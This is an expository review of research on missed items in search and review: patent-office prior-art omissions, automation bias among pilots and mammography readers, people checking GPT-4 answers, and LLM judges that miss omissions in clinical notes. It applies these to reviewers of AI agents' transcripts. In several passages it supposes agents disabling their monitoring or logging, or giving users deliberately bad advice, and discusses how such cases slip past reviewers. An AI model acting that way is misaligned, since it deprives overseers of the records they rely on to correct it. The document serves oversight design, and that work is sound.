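Retrieval tests measure tools, but a professional examiner can also reformulate a query, follow citations and ask a colleague. The international patent system provides a way to check how complete examiners' searches are. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an applicant files one international application, and a patent office prepares an international search report listing the relevant prior art it found. The applicant has about 30 months from the first filing to decide where to seek a patent. The patent offices of those countries then examine the application themselves and can cite patents that the report left out.

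Wada (2016), in *Obstacles to prior art searching by the trilateral patent offices*, compared the two stages for 97,828 inventions first filed between 2002 and 2005, each with applications at the European, US and Japanese patent offices. Examiners had cited earlier patents against these inventions about 1.06 million times, counting each pair of citing and cited patent families once. International search reports had already listed 38.8% of these citations.

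A miss here is any patent that the search report did not list but one of the three offices later cited. By that definition, the first search missed 61%. Two things inflate this figure as an estimate of one minus recall. Applicants often amend their claims after the report, and an examiner may then need prior art that was irrelevant to the original version. Wada also had to count every examiner citation, including those that only supply background, because the US records did not show which ones had been used to reject a claim. But the data also leave out patents that all three offices overlooked, scientific articles, and anything that came to light only in a lawsuit, which lowers the figure.

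The pattern of misses is more informative than the total, since most of these problems affect all patents alike. For applications from Europe, earlier patents of Japanese origin were much less likely to be in the search report than those of European origin. As a rough estimate from Wada's probit model, which turns a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability, if a Japanese patent had a 30% chance of being in the report, an otherwise similar European patent would have had a 56% chance. For applications from Japan, Japanese patents had the advantage, and it was larger. If a US patent had a 30% chance, a similar Japanese patent would have had a 73% chance.

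By law, it makes no difference where or in what language somebody disclosed an invention. Examiners are still better at finding local disclosures, which Wada attributes to local training, language and industry. Applications from the United States were an exception, since European patents were slightly easier to find for them than American ones.

Searches for longer applications also missed more earlier patents. In the model for European applications, twenty additional claims reduce a 50% chance of finding an earlier patent to 39%. Searches were most complete in pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and organic chemistry. Wada suggests that applicants in these fields search thoroughly before they file, which would mean that the official search looks better partly because of the applicants' own searches.

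### Three offices, three sets of reasons

A stricter comparison would count only the patents that examiners used to reject a claim. The European and Japanese offices mark such citations X or Y. The US office does not, but its rejection letters list the patents it relied on. Wada (2018), in *The Choice of Examiner Patent Citations for Refusals*, used a database of the patent numbers in those letters to compare the three offices on 43,207 inventions. Every office had rejected at least one claim of each invention because of an earlier patent. Together, the offices had used 408,076 earlier patents, again counting families.

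| Offices that used the earlier patent to reject | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Japan only | 147,868 | 36.2% |
| United States only | 127,556 | 31.3% |
| Europe only | 75,441 | 18.5% |
| Japan and Europe | 19,764 | 4.8% |
| United States and Europe | 16,484 | 4.0% |
| United States and Japan | 11,035 | 2.7% |
| All three | 9,928 | 2.4% |

Of these patents, 86% were used by only one office and 2.4% by all three. The result hardly changes with a broader definition of a patent family. It is also much the same for inventions that went through the international route (2.6% used by all three), even though every office could have consulted the search reports for those inventions.

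If a miss is a patent that another office used and this one did not, the Japanese office missed 54% of the total, the US office 60% and the European office 70%. This measure ranks the European office last, but Wada's earlier study reports that it has the best reputation for searching, and its search reports had listed the largest share of the patents cited later. The likely reason is that an examiner needs only enough prior art to reject the claim. An examiner who finds one excellent document can stop, while one who finds three weaker documents has to combine them. Low overlap between two offices may therefore mean that each missed what the other found, or that there were many sufficient grounds for rejection and each office picked a few.

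Every office in this sample found grounds for rejection despite the disagreement over documents. But the sample excludes inventions that one of the offices allowed straight away. Those would include the cases where an office missed the only document that could have defeated the claim, and these cases would show the harm of an omission most clearly.

When American and European examiners cite the same patent, they may not have found it independently. If they did, the patent is probably important, and if they independently arrived at the same list, perhaps little is left to find. Wada (2020), in *When do the USPTO examiners cite as the EPO examiners?*, checked whether the European search had marked the same patents that the US office had used for rejections, 274,100 in all. Matches were more frequent after the European search report had come out than before.

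The information can reach the US office through applicants, because US law obliges them to disclose any relevant prior art they know of, including whatever a European report has just listed. An American examiner can then cite it without having searched for it. Wada found the increase clearest for inventions first filed outside the United States. But when the US office rejected an application repeatedly, its citations matched the European ones less often, presumably because the dispute had moved on to other points.

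Suppose a European report lists four patents, and an American examiner reads it, cites the same four and stops. The two searches agree completely, but the second found nothing new, and it might have found more if the examiner had never seen the report. Wada points out that a second examiner could also use the time saved to look elsewhere, in which case sharing the report would make the combined search more complete. Matching citations alone can't show which of these happened. Even two separate searches can agree because both miss the same hard-to-find patents.

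The same difficulty would arise if a patent office wanted to publish the recall of an AI search tool. A fair test would need a random group of applications whose examiners search without the tool. The office would save the tool's list for each application on the day of filing, then count how many of the patents that examiners later use for rejections were on it. Examiners who had seen the list would tend to cite from it, which would inflate the tool's measured recall. Even the fair test would measure recall only against what those examiners found, and the studies above suggest that one examiner finds only part of the relevant prior art.

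### Counting misses by text similarity

Lei and Wright tried to measure omissions without waiting for another office to find them. They took 22,300 US patents, applied for between 1990 and 1995, whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. A company called M-CAM ran its own language-analysis software over earlier patents and flagged those that closely resembled each of the 22,300 in wording but that the patent did not cite. Lei and Wright treated the flagged patents as missed, and calculated

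share missed = missed patents / (missed patents + cited patents).

A patent that cites 12 earlier patents and has 8 similar ones it does not cite would have a share missed of 40%.

Misses in this study are therefore identified by similar text, and no examiner has confirmed that the flagged patents were relevant. To check the software, Lei and Wright looked at six well-known patents that the US office had revoked after a public-interest group challenged them. The software's list of missed patents included the prior art that defeated the patent in three of the six cases. A much looser list, which included everything with some linguistic link, contained it in five. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they are consistent with the experiment with the business students, because in half of them the text of the decisive prior art was not similar enough to make the main list.

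Lei and Wright used the European office's decision as a second opinion on each invention and found that patents with a higher share missed were more likely to succeed there. One would expect the reverse, since the examiner had overlooked more of the evidence against those patents. The relationship held when they compared patents that the same US examiner had handled in the same technology and year. Simple averages showed it less consistently. Successful patents had a significantly higher share missed in 10 of 30 technical fields, and there was no significant difference in the other 20.

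Their explanation is that examiners search hardest when they suspect that an application is bad. They set this out in a small model. The examiner chooses a search effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the share of the prior art that the search finds. Searching costs C₀e². If the examiner finds little, a determined applicant will press on and obtain the patent, which happens with probability 1 − e. Granting a patent that did not deserve it costs the examiner C₁. If the examiner believes that the application is unpatentable with probability p, the total expected cost is

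C₀e² + C₁(1 − e)p,

and the effort that minimises it is

e = C₁p / 2C₀.

Search effort therefore rises in proportion to suspicion. If C₁ is twice C₀, an examiner who is 80% sure that an application is bad will find 80% of the prior art, while one who puts the chance at 10% will find only 10%. Among granted patents, the most thoroughly searched are then those that worried the examiner most.

The later journal version, *Why weak patents?*, also concludes that US examiners devote more search effort to weaker patents. This evidence is limited because the data could not distinguish prior art the examiner found from prior art the applicant disclosed, and because the measure inherits every error in M-CAM's secret algorithm. But the argument does not depend on patents. Whenever searching takes effort and the searcher has a prior opinion, the cases that look fine will get the least thorough search,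 and omissions are most likely where nobody expected to find anything.

### From patents to transcripts

Someone searching AI agents' transcripts for interference with monitoring faces the same problem with wording as a patent examiner, whether or not an agent meant to disguise what it did. The experiment with the business students suggests asking the people who run the monitoring system for search terms, such as the names of its configuration files and alert addresses, before relying on a similarity search. The *DAPFAM* results suggest testing the search tool on misconduct from parts of the business that its developers did not draw examples from, and reporting those results separately.

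Transcripts are easier to search than patents in one respect, because an applicant controls nearly every word of a patent application, while a transcript usually includes the agent's commands, recorded by logging software as they run. A reviewer can therefore search for any change to a particular file, however the agent described it. This doesn't help with misconduct that leaves no trace in the commands, such as giving a user deliberately bad advice.

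An AI system stays in use when its reviewer finds nothing, just as an applicant gets a patent when the examiner finds nothing. If reviewers behave like Lei and Wright's examiners, they will scrutinize a model with a good reputation less, and its record will stay clean partly for that reason. A company can prevent this by setting the amount of searching in advance or at random, so that it does not depend on how trustworthy the model seems.

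The 38.8% of later citations listed in a search report and the 2.4% overlap between patent offices do not measure the recall of an assistant reading transcripts. Like an examiner, a reviewer who wants to know whether an agent has ever disabled its monitoring can stop at the first case, but one who needs to know how often it happens, or who was affected, has to find every case. If the goal were to find everything, each patent in the table that only one office used would count as a miss by the other two.

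A company's transcripts are also private, and usually nobody searches them a second time. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident by accident, and no second office was due to examine the same material. Patent offices can study their omissions because each search leaves a dated list to compare with later finds. If an AI company kept a similar record of its assistant's queries, rejections and results, staff could check it against any new case found months later.

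## Whether human reviewers notice what is missing

Each search described so far ended with a person reading the results, and a careful reader might notice that something was missing. A patent examiner might find it odd that a search on folding hinges returned no patents on furniture. Psychologists studied a similar question when aircraft cockpits gained computers that monitored the instruments and flagged problems. They used the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely on such a machine instead of checking for themselves.

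### When an automated aid stays silent

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events over eight flights and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

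Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%, although both groups had the same gauges and map in front of them. (Skitka calls these misses "omission errors," but here the omission is the aid's silence, and the question is how often a person catches it.)

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it, because they did much better on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly. Anyone who judged the aid by the total would have approved it without learning that it made people far worse at noticing events the aid failed to report.

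The students who used the aid underestimated its reliability, so overconfidence in it does not explain their misses. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of monitoring tended to miss more events. Apparently, people can know that an aid is fallible and still stop looking for events it does not announce.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Some learned that they must verify every instruction from the aid. Others learned about two kinds of mistake, missing events the aid didn't announce and following its wrong instructions, and how to avoid them, including by watching the gauges when the aid was silent. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the training,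 the prompts or the second person made a significant difference. People taught about both mistakes did follow fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six instead of 3.84.

People can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses an event. The "Verify" prompt came with the aid's instructions, so it could not appear for a missed event. It is more surprising that a second person didn't help. However, co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and a co-pilot who only had to watch the gauges might have caught more.

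Professional pilots can also miss problems that automation fails to report. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this was a post hoc correlation. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing expected cues that had never appeared.

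All these people had an easier job than the safety reviewer with 300 transcripts, because they could have caught every omission by looking at another part of the screen. The reviewer's screen doesn't show the other 9,700 transcripts.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Computer-aided mammography allows a test with experts and real cases. The software marks areas of a breast X-ray that might be abnormal, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In an English trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, the software did not significantly change the readers' average performance. But it missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it misses one.

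*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a set of 60 cases with many more software failures. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them, either marking only the wrong places or marking nothing. Twenty readers from the earlier trial saw the cases with the software's marks. They recalled surprisingly few of the cancers, so the researchers showed the same cases without marks to 19 other readers to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

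| Cancers | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

The cases were hard, but the software also seems to have made readers miss more cancers. Experienced readers who knew where to look judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

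The two groups were not randomly assigned, which weakens the comparison. Readers with the software also did nine points worse on the correctly marked cancers, where it should have helped, and they recalled fewer healthy women. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If the nine points measure that difference between the groups, missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, and misplaced marks account for only about four of the 13 points in the row above.

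Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers treated an unmarked X-ray as a sign of health, which their experience had given them some reason to do. The software put so many marks on healthy breasts that a mark meant little, while in each set of 60 cases from the earlier trial, only one or two of the roughly 7 to 13 unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, so the absence of marks was much less reassuring.

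The software missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, compared with about 30% in the earlier trial, but the readers did not seem to notice the change. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

### Are omissions harder to catch than errors?

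The evidence is mixed on whether human reviewers find omissions harder to catch than errors. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from conversations, suggests that omissions may be harder to catch because doing so means "recognising what is absent rather than correcting what is present."

In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. According to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

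The newest radiology evidence, from August 2026, concerns written reports, not images. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to check 200 reports. Half were error-free, and the rest contained 120 errors that radiologists had made in routine work. Two of the four radiologists in the study caught a larger share of the omissions than of the wrongly added content, and the other two did the opposite. On average, the four caught 73% of the omissions and 78% of the additions, but this difference means little with only 32 omissions and 19 additions. Two readers with no medical training caught 31% and 6% of the omissions.

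These rates are much higher than in the Biro study, probably because the omissions were easier to see. Zhou and colleagues excluded any error that required another look at the images, so a reader could find every remaining error from the text alone. Fox and colleagues cite two other recent findings, that twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the missing words in reports and that clinicians with the source document beside them caught about half of the omissions.

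The students in Skitka's study caught omissions more often than errors. They responded to 59% of the unannounced events but resisted only 35% of the wrong instructions. The scoring somewhat favoured this result because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, but the gap is large.

So people do not always find omissions harder to catch. In each of these studies, however, the reviewer had something to compare the output with, such as a gauge, a source document or the rest of a sentence. A physician answering a patient, for example, can usually reread the patient's message. When an assistant has chosen 300 transcripts from 10,000, those 300 contain nothing to compare the selection with, so the catch rates above are probably far too high for this case.

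### Looking for contradictions and not finding any

A diligent reviewer can look for what the assistant left out. Researchers have tested how well this works in studies of scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time," and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

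GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After hours of research, participants were right on 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer also rose after the research when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right.

Several participants explained why. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. But finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong.

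Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should then be

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 81%

confident in the answer. If the research exposed 90% of wrong answers, the figure would be 97%. A small rise in confidence after a fruitless search is therefore reasonable, even when the answer happens to be wrong.

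But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall. In the first example, research exposes three in ten of them, and confidence in those drops to zero. The average for wrong answers is then 0.70 × 81%, or 57%, down from 75%. In the experiment, the average rose, which suggests that participants overrated their own searches. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, so a few with especially misleading evidence online could have contributed to the rise.

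Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right. This is consistent with participants answering on their own when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, which would beat either party alone without anyone catching the model's mistakes. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. But if deference explained much of the success, we can learn little from the result about whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

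### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google DeepMind, compared showing reviewers an assistant's verdict, its explanation or only the evidence it found. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's model, were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this work. The study concentrated on 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and the AI's verdicts were right on only about 60% of them.

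| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results only | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% (no significant change) |
| Verdict only | better | no significant change |
| Verdict and confidence score | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | worse |
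| Opposing arguments for both verdicts | no significant change | no significant change |

Only the quotations helped raters when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations also helped when the AI was right, but made its wrong verdicts more persuasive. By a later round, the raters had had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with verdict and confidence score made them significantly less accurate.

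An assistant that shows its evidence without giving a verdict still influences raters through its choice of evidence. Suppose a rater is checking the sentence "This drug is approved for children," and the web has two pages announcing the approval and one reporting its later withdrawal. If the assistant quotes only the first two, the rater will probably accept the sentence, even without a verdict or explanation supporting it.

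Jain and colleagues did not test whether raters notice missing evidence. They divided their results by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was complete, and they acknowledge that the evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. If so, the 64% shows that raters can draw a better conclusion than the AI from good evidence, but not that they notice when evidence is missing. A direct test would remove the decisive quotation from some of the lists, keep everything else the same, and count how many raters looked for it.

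The mammography study is probably the closest existing substitute. The software marked evidence on the X-rays but gave no verdict on whether a woman had cancer, and readers had the complete X-rays. They still appear to have missed more of the cancers the software had not marked, which is a discouraging sign for evidence-only assistance.

Jain and colleagues' overall procedure also left some errors out of human view. It accepted the AI's verdict whenever the AI was confident enough and sent only the other 280 sentences to people. When raters were shown the quotations and decided by majority vote, the procedure reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set, up from 87.7% for the AI alone. The paper's figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 170 remaining errors were among the sentences the AI had judged confidently. Better presentation could not have helped with those errors, because no human rater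 saw them.

### Simple remedies

Reviewers could write down what they expect before they see the assistant's output. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI advice. But everyone in Recchia and colleagues' experiment recorded a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its mistakes.

A list of expected contents might work better than a probability, because each entry gives the reviewer something specific to look for. Before opening the 300 transcripts, the safety reviewer could list the teams whose agents can change monitoring settings, then check whether the transcripts include any from each team. If a team has none, it may have had no misconduct, but the reviewer has a reason to search its records.

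None of these experiments tried such a list, but a small exercise by Fox and colleagues is encouraging. They asked a physician whether one named fact was present in each of ten clinical notes. They had deleted the fact from six, and the physician correctly reported it missing from all six. Ten notes are very few, and the physician was one of the study's authors. Still, "Does this note mention the allergy?" is plainly easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" The reviewer should keep the list in writing and tick off entries against the output, since the pilots' false memories suggest that people can easily believe they saw what they expected to see.

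Checklists have a poor record when they come from the assistant or cover only what it provides. GPT-4's six research questions, in effect a checklist, did not improve accuracy. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Some participants worked through the questions, found that everything agreed with GPT-4, and stopped. The "Verify" prompts in Skitka's simulator had a similar flaw, because they directed attention only to events that the aid had announced. A checklist for omissions would have to cover things outside the output, such as which data stores the assistant never opened and what other names people use for the same event.

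Having reviewers search without the assistant first seems like the most direct protection, but telling them to do so may not be enough. The mammography readers had been told to examine the X-rays in the normal way before looking at the software's output, but they may not have complied, since they had both in front of them. Alberdi and colleagues also think that some readers saw an abnormality, then decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Searching first cannot prevent that unless the reader's first findings are recorded and kept.

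A reviewer of transcripts should therefore search without the assistant and save the results before opening the assistant's 300 transcripts. A reviewer who reads those first will probably borrow search terms from them and find similar transcripts. Any relevant transcript in the saved results but not among the 300 is a proven omission. If there are none, the reviewer has learned much less, because their own search may have missed the same transcripts, just as Blair and Maron's lawyers missed most of the relevant documents without realising it.

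## Whether a second AI model notices what is missing

Few reviewers have time to search 10,000 transcripts, but a second AI model can read them all. Companies already use LLM judges, language models that check another system's output, to catch invented or distorted content. If a judge could also detect omissions, it could take over a search that people do badly.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models could identify which lines were missing from a document, given the original and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The 4,302 test cases used poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. A simple program could do the task perfectly by comparing the two versions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71%. It scored 95%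 on numbers and 87% on poems but only 31% on code, where no model scored above 40%.

Added lines were much easier to find than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting any, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. Part of that advantage may come from Harry Potter lines looking out of place in a code change. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for a reviewer worried about one critical fact.

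Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a transformer model uses to draw on earlier text. At each step, the model compares a "query" with a "key" for every earlier piece of text and takes most of its information from the closest matches. An inserted line has keys, but a deleted line has none in the edited copy, so the model must detect that a line in the original has no counterpart.

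To test this, the researchers put a visible "missing line" marker at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and its score on code rose from 36% to 65%. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where to look, which would help almost any reader. Markers aren't a remedy either, since only someone who already knows about a gap can mark it.

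Newer models do better on part of this test. The AbsenceBench leaderboard page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14 models, but *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports results for Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored 99% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code, it scored 23% with one reconstruction of the test from the original paper and 45% with another, so a single published score can depend as much on the test software as on the model.

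Omissions may be even harder to detect in scanned documents, because scanning software often leaves stray spaces inside words. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) added such spaces to contracts and maths problems. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku got worse at finding deleted lines as the number of spaces increased, then partly recovered once spaces separated nearly every letter. Typical scanning errors fall in the damaging middle range. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but not Gemini, and worked examples did not reverse Gemini's decline.

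The weakness also appears in images and in more recent models. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 images with an essential part edited out. The models recognised that the part was gone in 40% to 70% of the images, while human annotators did so in 98%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54%. When the models were wrong, they more often reported the part as clearly visible than as hard to see.

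All nine models missed the same 73 of the 452 images. If their mistakes had been independent, the chance of all nine missing a given image would have been about 0.15%, and the expected number of such images would have been less than one. Some images were probably harder than others, which limits the benefit of adding more judges, because judges tend to miss the same omissions.

### Judges that compare a note with its source

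Most judges have a harder task than the one in *AbsenceBench*. A summary rewords its source and omits much of it by design, so the judge must decide which omissions matter. Fu and colleagues caution that a model could solve their benchmark and still fail to notice a missing reasoning step or piece of evidence.

Fox and colleagues had judges assess clinical notes after reading each note and the transcript of its consultation. The researchers needed notes with a known gap. They could not treat clinicians' own notes as correct, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from the transcript. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match, and made a copy with one planted error. In 298 of the 500 resulting pairs, the copy had a fact removed, and in the other 202 it had something added or altered.

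The researchers' main measure is called paired discrimination. It tells how often the clean note gets a higher score from the judge than the copy with the planted error, and a tie counts as half a success. A judge that guesses scores 0.5. They built eight judges by combining three choices: whether to ask about accuracy alone or also about completeness, whether to request a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times.

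The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Judges from Google's Gemini family showed the same imbalance. Fox and colleagues think this imbalance may be specific to machines, since physicians in one study caught omissions and errors about equally often.

Paired discrimination also overstates how well a judge would do in real use, where there is no complete version of the note to compare with. On single notes, one judge flagged 42% of those with an omission but also 32% of the clean ones. The judge with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones.

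### Why better prompts and more votes did not help

Asking about completeness as well as accuracy made the judges flag more notes, both with and without omissions, and asking for a score made them flag fewer of both. Either change moves the judge's threshold for flagging a note, so catching more omissions also means raising more false alarms.

Voting works when a judge is right more often than wrong and its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Here, a judge that scored each note once gave both notes the same score in 63% of the omission pairs. Scoring each note eight times reduced the ties to 41%, but the judge favored the wrong note in some of the pairs that were no longer tied, and paired discrimination rose only from 0.585 to 0.634.

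The wording of the judge's instructions had a small effect. The researchers' own commercial judge had an instruction that "omissions are NOT errors," and deleting it did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26% with no increase in false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12% of clean notes and its paired discrimination was only 0.556.

The researchers then tried GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on training examples, has a model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score better. The best rewrite of a standard judge prompt met the selection criterion but improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations that the search had not used.

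Fox and colleagues argue that under any of these remedies, the judge must still decide whether anything is missing, with nothing in the note to examine. The judge can check an invented symptom by looking for it in the transcript, but to catch a missing allergy it must first identify the allergy as something to look for.

An early GEPA search had found a better approach. Its winning prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one. But the researchers had switched off reasoning and limited answers to 1,024 tokens (about 750 words), so the judge had no room to follow the instruction.

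### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Fox and colleagues also built this approach as a series of separate steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per note. It never sees the note, so a gap in the note cannot influence the list.
2. Another model removes duplicate and unsupported facts, and grades the others as critical, supporting or peripheral.
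3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is fully present, partly present or absent. It takes a second look at facts it could not find.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This turns a question about absence into many questions about presence, such as "Does this note record the clindamycin allergy?"

Asking the judge for a separate answer on each fact helps more than giving it the list. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. With a similar list and a separate answer for each fact, it reached 0.786. Even a judge with both the list and a large reasoning budget reached only 0.699.

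The way the system combines the answers also affects how many omissions it catches. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the share of facts present by only 2.6 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the harmless gaps in ordinary notes. In one test, flagging notes with a low share of facts present caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same answers and the same false alarm rate.

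The other working version is the GEPA prompt with reasoning switched on. It does the listing and checking in a single call and scores the note, and the system flags any that gets less than 10 out of 10. The table compares both versions with three of the ordinary judges.

| Judge | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
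|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check in separate steps | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

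The single prompt finds more omissions and costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps. But it returns only a score, so someone has to reread the note against the transcript to find the problem. The separate steps name the missing fact and quote the passage that mentions it. However, they are poor at catching invented content, because adding a false statement to the note doesn't remove any of the listed facts. A team that uses them needs another judge for errors of commission.

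Neither version can be adjusted to match the other. Lowering the single prompt's threshold by one point cuts detection to 14%, and if the separate steps flagged missing "supporting" facts, they would flag 36% of clean notes.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes, 300 of which omit something important. The separate steps would flag about 74 of those 300 and 19 of the other 700. That is a useful list of notes to correct, but 226 of the 907 unflagged notes would still have an omission. The absence of a flag therefore lowers the chance of an omission only from 30% to 25%, or to 22% with the single prompt. A manager who treated unflagged notes as complete would make much the same mistake as the mammography readers who took an unmarked X-ray as a sign of health.

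The advantage of the separate steps probably isn't just a product of the test's design. The test might have favoured them because they resemble the way Fox and colleagues built it, but a simpler list-and-check method, with its own prompts and a different model writing the list, scored about as well on the same pairs. A physician also sided with the separate steps over the best ordinary judge on all ten notes where the two disagreed, but the physician co-wrote the study.

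The advantage is smaller with other models and settings. An ordinary Gemini judge caught 16.5% of omissions and the separate steps caught 22.1%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Reasoning also raised an ordinary judge's paired discrimination to 0.670, about the same as the single prompt's 0.669 on the same pairs. Nobody tested whether that judge could also flag single notes reliably.

### Results on real notes

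Both methods behaved differently on notes from commercial products. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had three such products write 565 notes on 142 consultations, and found at least one verified failure in 31% of the notes. They ran both methods on 261 of the notes. At the original thresholds, the separate steps flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of those with no verified failure. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively.

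Real notes leave out many things, while each test note had only one planted gap. With a new threshold set on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32% of the omissions at a 5% false-alarm rate. Anyone who adopts such a judge therefore needs notes of their own with known omissions to set its threshold.

Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions, because what counts as an omission depends on how strict the reviewers are. In the audit of commercial notes, changing only the instructions to a reviewing model raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%. A claim that a judge found few omissions therefore means little unless readers know how the judge defined an omission.

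### When the missing fact appears somewhere else

Doctors often record a fact twice, for example as a finding under "Examination" and again in the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Fox and colleagues removed the main statement from 57 notes and left the repetition. The separate steps flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), about as often as it flags clean notes.

This is unsurprising, because the judge checks whether the note contains the fact, and it does, so arguably nothing is missing. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a doctor who turns straight to the examination section would not see it.

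Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section for the facts that belong there, but nobody has tested this. A summary of AI agents' transcripts could have the same flaw if it mentioned a case of disabled logging in a later paragraph on software maintenance but left it out of the list of incidents. A check of the whole summary would find the case, but a manager who read only the list would miss it.

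### Who checks the list?

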